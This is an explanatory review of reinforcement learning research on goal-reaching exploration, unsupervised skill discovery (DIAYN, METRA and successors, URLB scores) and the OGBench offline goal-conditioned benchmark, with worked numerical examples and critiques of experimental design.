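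This would trap the agent if states' similarity to the goal never changed, but it falls in places the agent has already searched. At the start of training, all states have almost the same representation, so they all resemble the goal. The contrastive loss then rewards telling visited states apart. Anything their representations share doesn't help with this and takes up part of their fixed length.

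For example, suppose all visited states have a similarity of 0.9 to the goal but otherwise have nothing in common. A correct match can score 1, and a wrong one scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With three candidates, the critic gives the correct one a probability of 0.38, for a loss of 0.98. If the shared part disappears, wrong matches score 0, the probability rises to 0.58 and the loss falls to 0.55. Training therefore removes the shared part, and with it the visited states' similarity to the goal. Unvisited states keep their high similarity, so the agent goes there next.

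Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal counts as a later state for every step along the route. Training then pulls the representations of those steps towards ψ(g), so the agent can return to the goal by following states with high similarity to it. The agent thus switches from exploring to repeating what worked, though no one programmed the switch. Bastankhah and colleagues compare this to R-MAX, a classical algorithm that assumes every unfamiliar state offers the maximum reward until it learns otherwise.

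The proof shows that similarity falls to zero in a simplified case where the goal is absent from the data, its representation stays fixed and all visited states start out equally similar to it. It doesn't cover the trail after success, which is an experimental finding. The proof also assumes that representations have a fixed length, a constraint that Liu and colleagues' original algorithm doesn't impose. Without it, the encoders could also separate states by making their representations longer, so the proof applies to a close variant of the original method.

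### Experiments without a neural network

To test whether this exploration depends on neural networks, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced them with a table in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. The table held 16 numbers for each position, which the contrastive loss adjusted directly. The program also knew the puzzle's rules. It still explored effectively and solved the puzzle. Before the first successes, the positions it visited most came to have low similarity to the goal, and afterwards they had high similarity, as the explanation predicts.

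The researchers then replaced the vectors with a separate number for each pair of state and goal. This version needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and its final success rate was low. They concluded that the exploration comes from low-rank representations, in which a few numbers per state determine all the similarities between states.

A likely reason is that changing a state's vector changes its similarity to every other state, including a goal that the agent has never seen. A separate entry for that goal gets no update until the goal appears in the data. The experiment is good evidence that neural networks aren't necessary, but weaker evidence that low rank explains the result. The three-disk puzzle has only 27 positions, so 16 numbers per position hardly compress it, and the test compared using vectors to using separate entries but didn't vary the size of the vectors.

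The most direct evidence that similarity guides the agent comes from interventions in a four-room maze, this time with neural networks. Bastankhah and colleagues overwrote the representations of a patch in one room with the goal's representation. The agent visited that room much more often, and often detoured through the patch even on trials where it reached the real goal. In another test, they moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal partway through training. The agent then headed for the nearest region of high similarity, even when a shorter path led to the goal.

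The explanation may also account for why practising on many goals worked poorly. In a version of the maze without neural networks, an agent that pursued a new random goal vector in every episode didn't push the similarity of visited states down to zero. It often got stuck in small areas where the similarity was slightly higher. However, random vectors are a harsher test than the sensible intermediate goals people chose for Liu and colleagues' baseline.

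### Keeping the agent out of a room

If the agent seeks similarity to the goal, lowering a place's similarity should keep the agent away from it. Bastankhah and colleagues set the representation of every state in one room of the maze to −ψ(g), the negative of the goal's representation, which gives the lowest possible similarity, −1. The agent avoided the room during training and afterwards, and found another way to the goal. This worked for each of the two rooms they tried.

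They call this safety-aware exploration, and it is appealing because it requires no penalty term in a reward function. But the forbidden room was an ordinary part of the maze, and the researchers had to specify exactly which states belonged to it. For a robot arm, someone would have to identify every state in which the arm might break something, which is much harder than marking a room on a map. The method also only makes a region unattractive, so when the only route to the goal leads through it, the agent has to weigh reaching the goal against avoiding the region, with no guarantee that it will stay out.

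### Where exploration breaks down

Aiming at a goal can keep an agent from exploring things that don't matter. Bastankhah and colleagues compared a single-goal agent with one that received a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states. In the plain four-room maze, the single-goal agent visited 90% of the cells and the curious agent 82%, so neither was selective. They then added a random number to the state in one room, a standard way to distract curious agents. The single-goal agent now visited 36% of the enlarged set of cells, compared with 91% for the curious one. With an extra dimension that the agent could control but didn't need, the figures were 40% and 65%.

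Experiments with unreachable goals have given conflicting results. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent an unreachable goal in a maze, it moved towards the goal, got stuck and left many states unexplored. In Bastankhah and colleagues' version, which used a table instead of a neural network, the agent eventually covered the whole maze and then wandered at random. Generalisation may explain the difference. A neural network tends to give neighbouring places similar representations, so the area next to an unreachable goal can keep attracting the agent, whereas a table treats each place separately. If so, neural networks affect how well the agent explores, even though it can explore without them.

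Longer tasks are also difficult. Park and colleagues, who developed the waypoint method on a sphere, fixed the goal at the farthest point of two ant mazes. Ordinary contrastive learning had some success there, which extends the finding to a walking body, and the waypoint method had more. Three of the other four baselines had none. In the same study, only the waypoint method stacked five cubes with a gripper.

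Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, applied the idea to teams of agents in battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent acts on its own observations, but all pursue one shared goal, such as defeating every opponent. In four battle scenarios, only their method achieved any success from the sparse signal, and in a fifth it almost tripled the win rate. A person still has to choose which features of the game define the goal, though the researchers report that the method isn't overly sensitive to this choice.

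Eysenbach co-authored all these studies, so they aren't independent replications. They all use simulation, mostly with compact descriptions of the state rather than camera images.

An agent trained this way can reach some other goals, but the evidence is mostly about goals on the way to the one it practised. Liu and colleagues tested their single-goal agents on the easier goals from the multi-goal baseline, which the agents could still reach, most clearly in the lid and peg tasks. This doesn't show that they could reach goals in a different direction. Bastankhah and colleagues had an agent pursue two goals at once by averaging their representations, and it reached both about equally often, but they had trained it on that combination. Liu and colleagues also tested transfer by training an agent to put a block in a box, then using its representations to start training on the bin task. This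 led to somewhat faster learning than starting from scratch.

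## Curiosity, state coverage and skill discovery on the Unsupervised RL Benchmark

Unlike single-goal agents, which explore to reach a goal, some unsupervised agents have no goal during pretraining. An algorithm instead rewards them for surprise, variety or recognisable behaviour. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) compared eight such algorithms on their Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB).

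### Long pretraining, short fine-tuning

URLB has three simulated bodies with four tasks each. Walker, a two-legged figure that can only move within a vertical plane, has to stand, walk, run and flip. Quadruped, a four-legged robot, has to stand, walk, run and jump. Jaco, a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper, has to reach four targets.

An agent first controls one of these bodies for up to 2 million steps without any task reward, then fine-tunes on a task for 100,000 steps with the reward. A score of 100% means the agent performs as well as a standard algorithm that trains on the task's reward for 2 million steps, with only a twentieth as much experience with rewards.

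All eight algorithms use the same learning method and differ only in the reward they compute during pretraining. Laskin and colleagues tested each algorithm twice, once with the positions and speeds of the agent's body as input and once with camera images. The body and the physics stay the same throughout, so the benchmark measures how quickly an agent adapts to a new reward.

### Three kinds of made-up reward

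Curiosity methods reward prediction errors. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) trains a network g to predict the next state, s′, and pays the agent wherever the prediction is poor:

r = ‖g(s, a) − s′‖²

An agent rewarded for prediction error moves on from familiar transitions because they become predictable and stop producing reward. But it can get stuck watching a television showing static, which stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. Random Network Distillation (RND) changes the prediction target from the next state to the output of a network with fixed random weights. Laskin and colleagues warn that RND can also get stuck on noise. A third method, Disagreement, trains five predictors and rewards the variance between their predictions. Once all five have trained on enough static, they make the same prediction and the reward disappears.

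Entropy methods reward the agent for being far from states it has already visited. Active Pre-training (APT) compares the current state with its 12 nearest neighbours, sⱼ, in a random batch of past experience:

r = Σⱼ log ‖s − sⱼ‖

Doubling the distance to every neighbour adds log 2, or 0.69, per neighbour. ProtoRL works similarly but measures distances to cluster centres it learns from the data.

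The best-known skill discovery method is DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced. It draws a code z at the start of each episode, and a classifier q tries to guess the code from each state the agent visits. The reward is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. With four equally likely codes, the reward is 0 if the classifier can only guess, 1.03 if it gives the correct code a probability of 70%, and log 4 = 1.39 if it is certain. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between states and codes, which measures how much seeing a state reduces the uncertainty about the code.

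### Scores in 2021 and since

None of the eight algorithms solved the benchmark. The best reached 40–70%. APT and ProtoRL led when the input was positions and speeds, and ICM led when it was images. Skill discovery methods did worst as a group and didn't have the top average score on any task. With positions and speeds as input, an agent without pretraining was competitive with most of the pretrained ones.

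In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pretraining left performance flat or reduced it. For example, ICM scored 384 points on Walker's running task after 100,000 steps of pretraining but 267 after 2 million, according to Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*. An agent with no pretraining scores 325.

Xiao and colleagues compared 13 pretraining methods in 1,560 training runs. These are some of the methods' scores, in points, after 2 million steps of pretraining, with positions and speeds as input.

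| Pretraining method | Walker: run | Quadruped: run | Jaco: reach bottom left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 325 | 157 | 72 |
| ICM (curiosity) | 267 | 125 | 88 |
| RND (curiosity) | 403 | 439 | 102 |
| APT (entropy) | 384 | 303 | 143 |
| ProtoRL (entropy) | 370 | 324 | 118 |
| DIAYN (skills) | 184 | 347 | 20 |
| METRA (skills) | 302 | 276 | 143 |
| CIC (skills and entropy) | 450 | 445 | 154 |
| SD3 (skills and novelty) | 451 | 471 | 151 |

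DIAYN more than doubled the score on Quadruped's running task but made the agent much worse at the other two tasks. Newer skill methods do far better. Over all 12 tasks, SD3, which Xiao and colleagues propose, scores 77%, while CIC and BeCL each score 75%. APT, the best method without skills, scores 68%. These figures average the middle half of the runs, which limits the influence of outliers. The top three are too close to rank with confidence, especially as SD3 is the researchers' own method.

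Skill discovery thus went from last place to first, though partly by borrowing from the other families. CIC adds APT's entropy reward to its skill reward, and SD3 adds a bonus for states that a skill has rarely visited. Borrowing a reward can also mean inheriting its weaknesses. Noise inflates an entropy reward by making states look more varied than they are. When Xiao and colleagues added noise during pretraining, CIC kept 72% of its normal performance on Walker and Quadruped, and SD3 kept 86%.

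### What to keep from pretraining

The biggest improvement with camera images came from changing what the agent learns during pretraining rather than how it explores. In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) gave agents a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, so the agents could practise on predicted trajectories as well as real ones.

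| Agent | Score with images |
|---|---|
| No pretraining, no world model | 17.7% |
| No pretraining, world model | 28.2% |
| Disagreement reward, no world model | 39.0% |
| Disagreement reward and world model (Plan2Explore) | 76.6% |
| The same, with selective fine-tuning | 83.1% |
| The same, with planning as well | 88.9% |
| The same, with a different curiosity reward | 93.6% |

A world model alone adds about 10 points and curiosity alone about 21, but together they add 59. Rajeswar and colleagues attribute this to what each network learns. The actor and critic learn to maximize the intrinsic reward, which is removed when fine-tuning starts. The world model learns how the body moves, which stays the same. Rajeswar and colleagues therefore always keep the world model and discard the critic. They keep the actor for Walker and Quadruped, whose rewards are frequent, and discard it for Jaco,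 whose rewards are sparse. Someone who knows something about the task has to decide whether to keep the actor.

The choice of exploration reward matters less in these results. Switching to a different curiosity reward added under 5 points, and every family of methods improved with more pretraining once it used a world model. With the robot arm, random actions produced more useful experience than the curiosity and entropy rewards.

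Researchers can also discard all the networks and keep only the recorded experience. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this approach ExORL in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022). An unsupervised agent explores and records what happens, researchers calculate a task's reward for every recorded step, and a new agent learns the task offline from the labelled data.

Offline learning usually needs special algorithms to keep the critic from overrating untested actions. With exploratory data, however, Yarats and colleagues found that ordinary algorithms matched or outperformed the best specialised ones. A likely reason is that a curious agent has tried many bad actions, so the data include their outcomes. Data from performing one task well contain few such mistakes. Yarats and colleagues conclude that generating data is as important for offline learning as improving algorithms.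 Their method requires a reward that a program can calculate from recorded states, which is easy in a simulator but often hard with a real robot.

### Skills a centimetre apart

DIAYN's reward explains its low scores. Suppose there are four skills, and each moves the robot to a different spot and keeps it there. If the spots are ten metres apart, the classifier identifies every skill with certainty, and the reward is log 4 = 1.39 per step. If the spots are one centimetre apart and the classifier can still identify every skill with certainty, the reward is the same. The agent therefore has no incentive to move the spots further apart.

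More skills raise the maximum reward but don't solve the problem. With 1,000 skills, the maximum is log 1,000 = 6.9, and the agent needs 1,000 distinguishable positions to reach it. If the classifier can distinguish positions one centimetre apart, all 1,000 fit in a square about 32 centimetres wide.

Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that even a slight difference can make two skills distinguishable, so they reward each skill for acting as randomly as possible. Two skills that act randomly close together would often visit the same states, so they have to spread out to remain distinguishable. For two skills in a grid world, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that splitting the grid into equal halves is optimal without the randomness bonus and close to optimal with it. But without the bonus, two skills that each stay on their own square do just as well.

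With DIAYN, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. An ant learned to jump and to walk along many curves, though never in a straight line. Some skills happened to solve standard benchmark tasks, and starting from the best one sped up later training on the task's reward.

Xiao and colleagues also found that DIAYN covers little ground. When they trained ten skills in a two-dimensional maze, DIAYN's paths were easy to tell apart but never reached the far corner. CIC's paths covered the whole maze but overlapped so much that the skills were hard to distinguish. Entropy and recognisability therefore conflict, and a method that combines them has to choose how much weight to give each.

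### METRA's reward for distance

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) changed the objective so that skills score higher the further apart they are. Mutual information measures how distinguishable the pairs of states and codes that occur together are from the pairs that would result from shuffling the codes, regardless of how far apart the states are. *METRA* replaces it with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

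The Wasserstein distance is hard to calculate directly, so they simplify it in four steps.

1. They use an equivalent form of the distance. It involves a function f(s, z) that scores pairs, and is the largest possible gap between the average score of the true pairs and that of the shuffled ones. The score may not change faster than the distance between states.
2. They write the score as φ(s) · z, where φ is a network that turns a state into a point with as many coordinates as the code.
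3. They count only the last state of the episode, s_T, and draw codes that average to zero. The shuffled pairs then contribute nothing, which leaves the average of φ(s_T) · z.
4. They subtract φ(s₀) · z, which also averages to zero because the starting state doesn't depend on the code. The difference between the last and first states is the sum of the changes at each step.

Each term of that sum becomes the reward for one step:

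r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, where ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

Park, Rybkin and Levine measure the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other, so a single step can have a length of at most 1 under φ. Without this limit, φ could increase the reward indefinitely by stretching the space, even if the robot barely moved.

Suppose a robot can move at most 2 centimetres per step, so φ maps 2 centimetres to a length of 1. If the code has length 1 and points east, a skill that ends 1 centimetre to the east earns a total reward of 0.5, and one that ends ten metres east earns 500. Moving back and forth earns nothing, because each backward step cancels a forward one. DIAYN would give the 1-centimetre and ten-metre skills the same reward, provided its classifier could recognise them.

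The policy and φ train together, with the policy learning to travel along z and φ learning to represent the features that allow the most travel. A robot can get from any leg pose to any other in a few steps but needs hundreds to cross a room, so a φ with only two coordinates tends to represent the robot's position rather than its leg pose. Park, Rybkin and Levine compare this to principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data by the directions in which they vary most.

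The METRA paper compares its method with 11 earlier ones on five simulated bodies and tasks. METRA was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around using just camera images. The curiosity and entropy methods mostly produced chaotic movement, and even with exact positions and speeds as input, they failed to explore the full area around the simulated ant. An agent can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere.

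A second policy that chose between fixed METRA skills to solve later tasks had the best or nearly the best score on all five tasks tested. An agent can also reach a goal g without further training by choosing the code that points from φ(s) to φ(g). This worked better than LEXA, a leading unsupervised goal-reaching method, on all five goal-reaching tasks.

Some choices in these experiments favoured METRA. The researchers measured coverage for the ant, quadruped and humanoid by x-y position, which is what a two-coordinate φ tends to capture. In the image-based locomotion tasks, they also coloured the floor so that the agent could work out its location. With a plain floor, the images would contain much less information about the robot's position, and φ would have less to represent.

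On URLB, METRA scores 61% in the tests by Xiao and colleagues, better than the older skill methods but worse than APT. On Quadruped's walking task it scores 200 points, slightly below the 229 of an agent with no pretraining. URLB fine-tunes the network starting from one randomly chosen skill, whereas in the METRA paper Park, Rybkin and Levine kept the skills fixed and trained a second policy to choose between them. A skill for running in an arbitrary direction may be a poor start for learning to stand or jump. Xiao and colleagues also trained every method with the same standard algorithm, which isn't the one METRA originally used.

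METRA's design has two limitations. It assumes that distances are the same in both directions, so if a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 100 steps to climb back, φ has to place the top and bottom one step apart. It also rewards only movement in a straight line through φ's space, which could limit the variety of skills.

### What mutual information can guarantee

Despite DIAYN's weakness, there is a theoretical argument for using mutual information. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that skills with the highest mutual information are not optimal for every reward, but that on average they provide the best starting point for the worst-case reward. The second result assumes that the agent adapts in a specific way.

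A small example illustrates the first result. Suppose an agent moves between rooms A, B and C and can spend at most 80% of its time in any one of them. For any reward that depends only on the room, one of six extreme policies is optimal, each of which spends 80% of the time in one room and 20% in another. Three skills are enough to reach the highest possible mutual information:

- 80% in A and 20% in B
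- 80% in B and 20% in C
- 80% in C and 20% in A

If a later task gives a reward of 1 per step in A and 0.5 per step in C, the best of these three skills averages 0.8 per step. The optimal policy, which spends 80% of its steps in A and 20% in C, averages 0.9, but it isn't one of the three.

The same example illustrates the second result. Averaged together, the three skills spend a third of the time in each room, and this average is equally far from all six extreme policies. If adapting is harder the further a policy has to move from its starting point, no other starting point makes the hardest case easier. This guarantee applies to an average of skills, so it has little relevance to URLB, where fine-tuning starts from a single skill. It also doesn't take into account which rewards people are likely to choose.

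### Whether METRA leaves mutual information behind

*Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) argues that the older framework of mutual information skill learning (MISL) can explain most of METRA's gains, and disputes that METRA succeeds because it abandons mutual information. It also introduces contrastive successor features, a mutual information method that performs about as well as METRA with fewer components.

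The formulas suggest that the two sides are closer than their names imply. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, use DIAYN's reward with codes that are directions on a sphere, and with a classifier whose certainty falls off smoothly as the angle from the correct direction grows. The reward then becomes

r = C + κ · μ(s) · z

where C and κ are constants and μ(s) is the direction the classifier assigns to the state. METRA's reward is also the product of a learned vector and the code. The main difference is that METRA scores the change between two states, whereas DIAYN scores the state itself. A robot that stands still in a recognisable pose therefore keeps earning DIAYN's reward but gets nothing from METRA's.

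Park, Rybkin and Levine note that METRA's full objective, before they simplify it, resembles contrastive learning, a common way to estimate mutual information. They also derive Wasserstein versions of DIAYN and two other mutual information methods. The centimetre example is a valid criticism of DIAYN, but it doesn't apply to every method that uses mutual information, because it assumes a small number of codes and a classifier that can identify them perfectly from one state. If the directions are continuous and the measurements are noisy, a longer movement reveals the direction more accurately, so mutual information increases with distance.

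The dispute matters more for explaining METRA than for using it. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests METRA and contrastive successor features, and classifies both as methods based on a distance metric.

### Reusing a skill

Park, Oh and colleagues found two problems that make METRA's skills hard to reuse. The first is that the behavior a code produces changes during training. A code that made the robot run north early on may later make it run east, but the stored trajectories keep their old labels. The algorithm then trains on contradictory examples, and reusing old data more often makes this worse.

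Their solution resembles hindsight relabelling, with codes in place of goals. After each episode, the algorithm relabels the episode with the direction the agent actually moved through φ's current space. If the agent received the code (1, 0) but moved from (0, 0) to (3, 4), the new label is (0.6, 0.8), the direction of that movement scaled to length 1. φ could then give every episode the same direction, which would make the labels trivially correct, so the researchers add a term that spreads the directions out.

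The second problem is that skills depend on where the robot starts. In pretraining, the robot always began at the same spot. When Park, Oh and colleagues moved the starting point, the same code produced different paths. The policy's input included the robot's coordinates, and the policy had learned to rely on them, although running doesn't require them. The researchers therefore remove from the input whatever φ already represents, which is mostly position, and leave the information about the body.

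With both changes, their method covered more ground than METRA, contrastive successor features, DIAYN and CIC in every environment they tested. It also learned usable skills for a simulated dog and a simulated fish, where the other methods failed. Measuring coverage during pretraining would not have revealed the second problem, because a skill can cover a lot of ground even if it works from only one starting point.

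Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, make skills reusable by building symmetry into the algorithm. On open ground, for example, a robot that can walk north can walk east by turning and making the same movements. They prove that if the environment has this kind of symmetry, METRA's type of objective always has an optimal solution that shares it, so the algorithm can ignore all other solutions. It covered more ground than a strong distance-based method while using less experience.

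### Which differences count

Diversity becomes a less useful aim as an agent's body becomes more complex. Rho, Trinh and colleagues applied METRA to a simulated human body with 69 actions. The arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and at random, so the motions varied but were useless.

The method uses 20 recorded human motions, such as walking, running, sidestepping and punching. Before the agent starts to act, a network learns to assign each recording its own direction on the sphere. DIAYN's reward then trains the agent to imitate a recording when the code points in that recording's direction, and to find variations when the code points between recordings. Unlike METRA, the method learned recognisable movements.

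The researchers built on DIAYN because they found that distance-based objectives don't combine well with reference motions. The formulas suggest this is because imitation needs a reward that is highest when the robot matches the recording. DIAYN's reward also has a maximum, whereas METRA's keeps increasing the further the robot goes. DIAYN's maximum means it can learn skills that differ by only a centimetre, but it is useful once someone has specified what the skills should look like.

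People can also give feedback while the agent is learning. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) have a labeller watch short clips and either name the type of behaviour, such as running, or mark it irrelevant. The agent then gets extra reward for behaviour that a network trained on these labels classifies as relevant.

In their experiments, undirected exploration rarely produced wanted behaviour. When they chose clips at random, only 15% of the labels for Quadruped and 2% of those for Hopper went to relevant behaviours. These percentages are low partly because behaviours counted as relevant only if they related to one of the four test tasks for each body.

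That definition also makes the method's results hard to compare with those of unsupervised methods. After fine-tuning, it outperformed methods that used no feedback, but a program generated its labels from the rewards of the test tasks, so the agent received information about the test during pretraining that the other methods did not. People gave labels only in a simple two-dimensional navigation task, where the researchers themselves provided 400 labels in about 20 minutes. These disagreed with the simulated labels 30% of the time, although the resulting skills looked similar.

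This kind of guidance predates the recent work. In 2018, Eysenbach and colleagues gave DIAYN's classifier only the ant's centre of mass, so that only skills that moved the body counted as different, and this improved performance on a navigation task. METRA rewards differences that take many steps to produce, which plays a similar role but does not have to be adapted to each robot. This approach works well when useful behaviour involves travelling and less well when it involves punching or standing still.

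Guidance also matters for safety. Laskin and colleagues warned that agents trained without task rewards might develop behaviour that people don't want, and could damage themselves or their surroundings. A reward for diversity does nothing to prevent this, because breaking something produces an outcome that is easy to distinguish from others.

Games can guide skill discovery without recordings or labels. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) had simulated robots compete against earlier versions of themselves at sumo, fencing, air hockey and boxing. One policy chooses one of five or six skills every ten steps, and a second policy carries it out. Both get a reward for doing well in the game, and the second also gets a DIAYN-style reward for making the skills distinguishable. The second policy can't see the opponent, so each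 skill has to work in much the same way whatever the opponent does.

After training, a person can take over from the first policy and select skills with a keyboard. People used these skills to get the robots through a maze and to push a cube. Neither task had been part of the games, and the robots needed no further training. This is better evidence that the skills are generally useful than the labelling experiment, because the guidance didn't come from the test tasks. However, a person chose the skills, so some of the success is due to human planning.

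The game is a reward whose rules people had to write, so this is no longer strictly reward-free learning. Rho, Kim and colleagues think that the game shapes the behaviour and that the diversity reward mainly ensures each skill does something different.

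## OGBench: reaching any goal from a fixed dataset

Most of the agents described so far gather their own data. In offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent must instead learn from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without rewards, how to get from any state to any other in as few steps as possible. Park and colleagues built OGBench in 2024 to measure how well algorithms do this. It has 8 types of environment and 85 datasets, and comes with tuned versions of six existing algorithms.

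The objective is a discounted count of arrivals at the goal, so shorter routes give a higher return. A goal is a full state, so for a robot ant it includes the ant's position and the angle of every joint. Each task has five fixed pairs of start and goal, with small random variations between attempts, and the score is the average success rate over the five pairs.

| Environment | What the agent does | Steps needed for the longest task |
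|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Steers a point through a maze | about 600 |
| AntMaze | Walks a four-legged robot through a maze | about 1,000 |
| HumanoidMaze | Walks a humanoid through a maze | about 3,000 |
| AntSoccer | Dribbles a ball with the four-legged robot | about 1,000 |
| Cube | Rearranges one to four cubes with a robot arm | about 400 |
| Scene | Operates a drawer, a window and their locks, and moves a cube | about 400 |
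| Puzzle | Presses buttons to solve a light puzzle | about 800 |
| Powderworld | Draws pictures with materials such as sand and fire | about 100 |

The datasets isolate particular difficulties, so comparing results on two datasets from the same maze shows how much one difficulty lowers performance. Most mazes have a "navigate" dataset of long journeys between random places and a "stitch" dataset of journeys at most four maze cells long, so that the agent has to combine as many as eight of them to reach a test goal. Some also have an "explore" dataset, in which the robot changes direction at random every 10 steps and its actions are very noisy. The mazes come in medium, large and giant sizes, with longer routes in the bigger ones. Another maze, the same size as the large one, has teleporters that add randomness.

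Stitching usually means combining the good parts of bad trajectories. Park and colleagues point out that reaching arbitrary goals requires stitching even if every recorded trajectory is perfect, because no dataset can include a trajectory for every pair of start and goal.

### What a light puzzle demands

The Puzzle environment is a physical version of the game Lights Out. Pressing a button switches its own light and those of its direct neighbours, and the goal is a particular pattern of lights. The recordings show a robot arm pressing buttons in random order.

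With three buttons in a row, button 1 switches lights 1 and 2, and button 2 switches all three. Pressing both changes only light 3, because lights 1 and 2 switch twice. An agent that tries to make the board look more like the goal with every press would therefore often go wrong.

The largest board has 4 × 6 buttons, which gives 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible patterns. The longest task takes more than 20 presses and about 800 steps, or over 30 steps per press. At that rate, recording each pattern once would take more than half a billion steps. There are about 280 trillion pairs of start and goal patterns. The agent has to learn what each button does regardless of the other lights, and then combine presses in ways it has never seen. Park and colleagues call this combinatorial generalisation.

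### How the six algorithms work

Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) is a form of imitation learning. For each recorded step, it treats a later state from the same trajectory as the goal and trains the policy to output the recorded action. Because it has no critic, it copies indirect routes as well as direct ones.

Goal-conditioned implicit value learning (GCIVL) and implicit Q-learning (GCIQL) estimate how good the best recorded behaviour is. To keep the critic from overrating untested actions, they use expectile regression, which learns only from recorded outcomes but gives more weight to the good ones. Suppose that half the recorded attempts from a junction take 10 steps to reach the goal and half take 20, and each step costs 1. Ordinary regression gives a value of −15. If errors on the good side count nine times as much, the estimate m satisfies

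0.9 × (−10 − m) = 0.1 × (m + 20)

so m = −11, which is close to the better outcome.

GCIQL has a critic that scores each action by averaging over the states it might lead to, and it applies the expectile only when comparing actions. GCIVL scores only states and applies the expectile to whichever state came next, so lucky outcomes raise its value estimates just as good actions do.

Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) learns distances. A quasimetric is a distance function d that is never negative, is zero from a state to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality:

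d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

The learned distance obeys the triangle inequality and, unlike METRA's distances, can differ by direction. The network's architecture guarantees these properties. Training pushes randomly chosen states apart while keeping the distance across each recorded step to at most 1. If one trajectory contains a step from A to B and another a step from B to C, the triangle inequality stitches them together by limiting the distance from A to C to 2. Training pushes the distance up to that limit unless the data contain a shorter route.

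Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) trains its critic on the same matching task as the online agents in earlier sections. Because CRL is a Monte Carlo method, it estimates where the recorded behaviour led, and the policy can only improve on that behaviour by one round of picking better actions.

Hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL) trains two policies with GCIVL's value function. A high-level policy picks a subgoal some way ahead, and a low-level policy picks actions to reach it. This probably helps because value estimates are noisy. Suppose a goal is 500 steps away and the estimates are typically wrong by 5 steps. A good action brings the goal only 1 step closer, which is too small a change to detect reliably, but a good subgoal 25 steps ahead makes a difference much larger than the error. Park and colleagues suggest that each policy also generalises better because its task is narrower.

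### Reading the 2024 scores

These are some of Park and colleagues' success rates, in per cent, with positions and speeds as input.

| Dataset | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant point maze, navigate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 68 | 27 | 46 |
| Giant point maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Point maze with teleporters, navigate | 25 | 45 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 18 |
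| Giant ant maze, navigate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
| Giant ant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ant maze with teleporters, navigate | 26 | 39 | 35 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 4×6 puzzle | 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| One cube | 6 | 53 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

HIQL can stitch a few pieces of journeys together almost without loss, but it fails when there are many. On the medium, large and giant ant mazes, it scores 96%, 91% and 65% when trained on long journeys, and 94%, 67% and 2% when trained on short ones. A long journey is direct evidence that a distant goal is reachable, and it contains the states on the way. With short journeys, the value of a distant goal depends on a chain of estimates, each of which inherits the errors of the one before. HIQL uses these values to choose its subgoals, so errors in them lead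 to worse subgoals.

CRL does worse at stitching, falling from 95% to 53% in the medium ant maze and from 83% to 11% in the large one. This fits its Monte Carlo critic, which is never trained on a true goal more than four cells away. Its 53% must come from the network generalising, as with the partial stitching of the deep online agents. The other algorithms also depend on generalisation. Park and colleagues found that training policies only on goals from the same trajectory worked better on most datasets, including in the Scene and Puzzle tasks, which need stitching. They found this unsatisfying because stitching then depends on the "seemingly 'magical'" generalisation of neural networks.

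QRL was the only algorithm to succeed at all on the giant point maze's stitch dataset, but it scored 0% with the ant in the same test. This is probably because a point's state is mostly its position, so a distance function only needs to learn the map, while an ant's distances also depend on its posture and how its legs have to move. *MSPR* (2026) similarly attributes QRL's lead in a smaller point maze to an objective that suits a purely geometric problem. Park and colleagues left the question open, and noted that point mazes are surprisingly hard for the other algorithms.

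### Why teleporters mislead a distance

In the teleport maze, an agent that enters a black hole comes out of one of three white holes at random, one of which is in a dead end. QRL scored 86% in the large point maze but 4% in the teleport maze, which is the same size.

Suppose the goal is 60 steps away on foot. A teleporter next to the agent sends it, with equal probability, to an exit 10 steps from the goal, an exit 50 steps from it, or a dead end it can't leave. With γ = 0.99, walking is worth 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55 and the teleporter is worth (0.90 + 0.61 + 0) / 3 = 0.50, so walking is better. But QRL treats every recorded step as one the agent can repeat at will. A single recorded teleport to the exit nearest the goal makes the goal look about 10 steps away, worth 0.90, so the agent chooses the teleporter.

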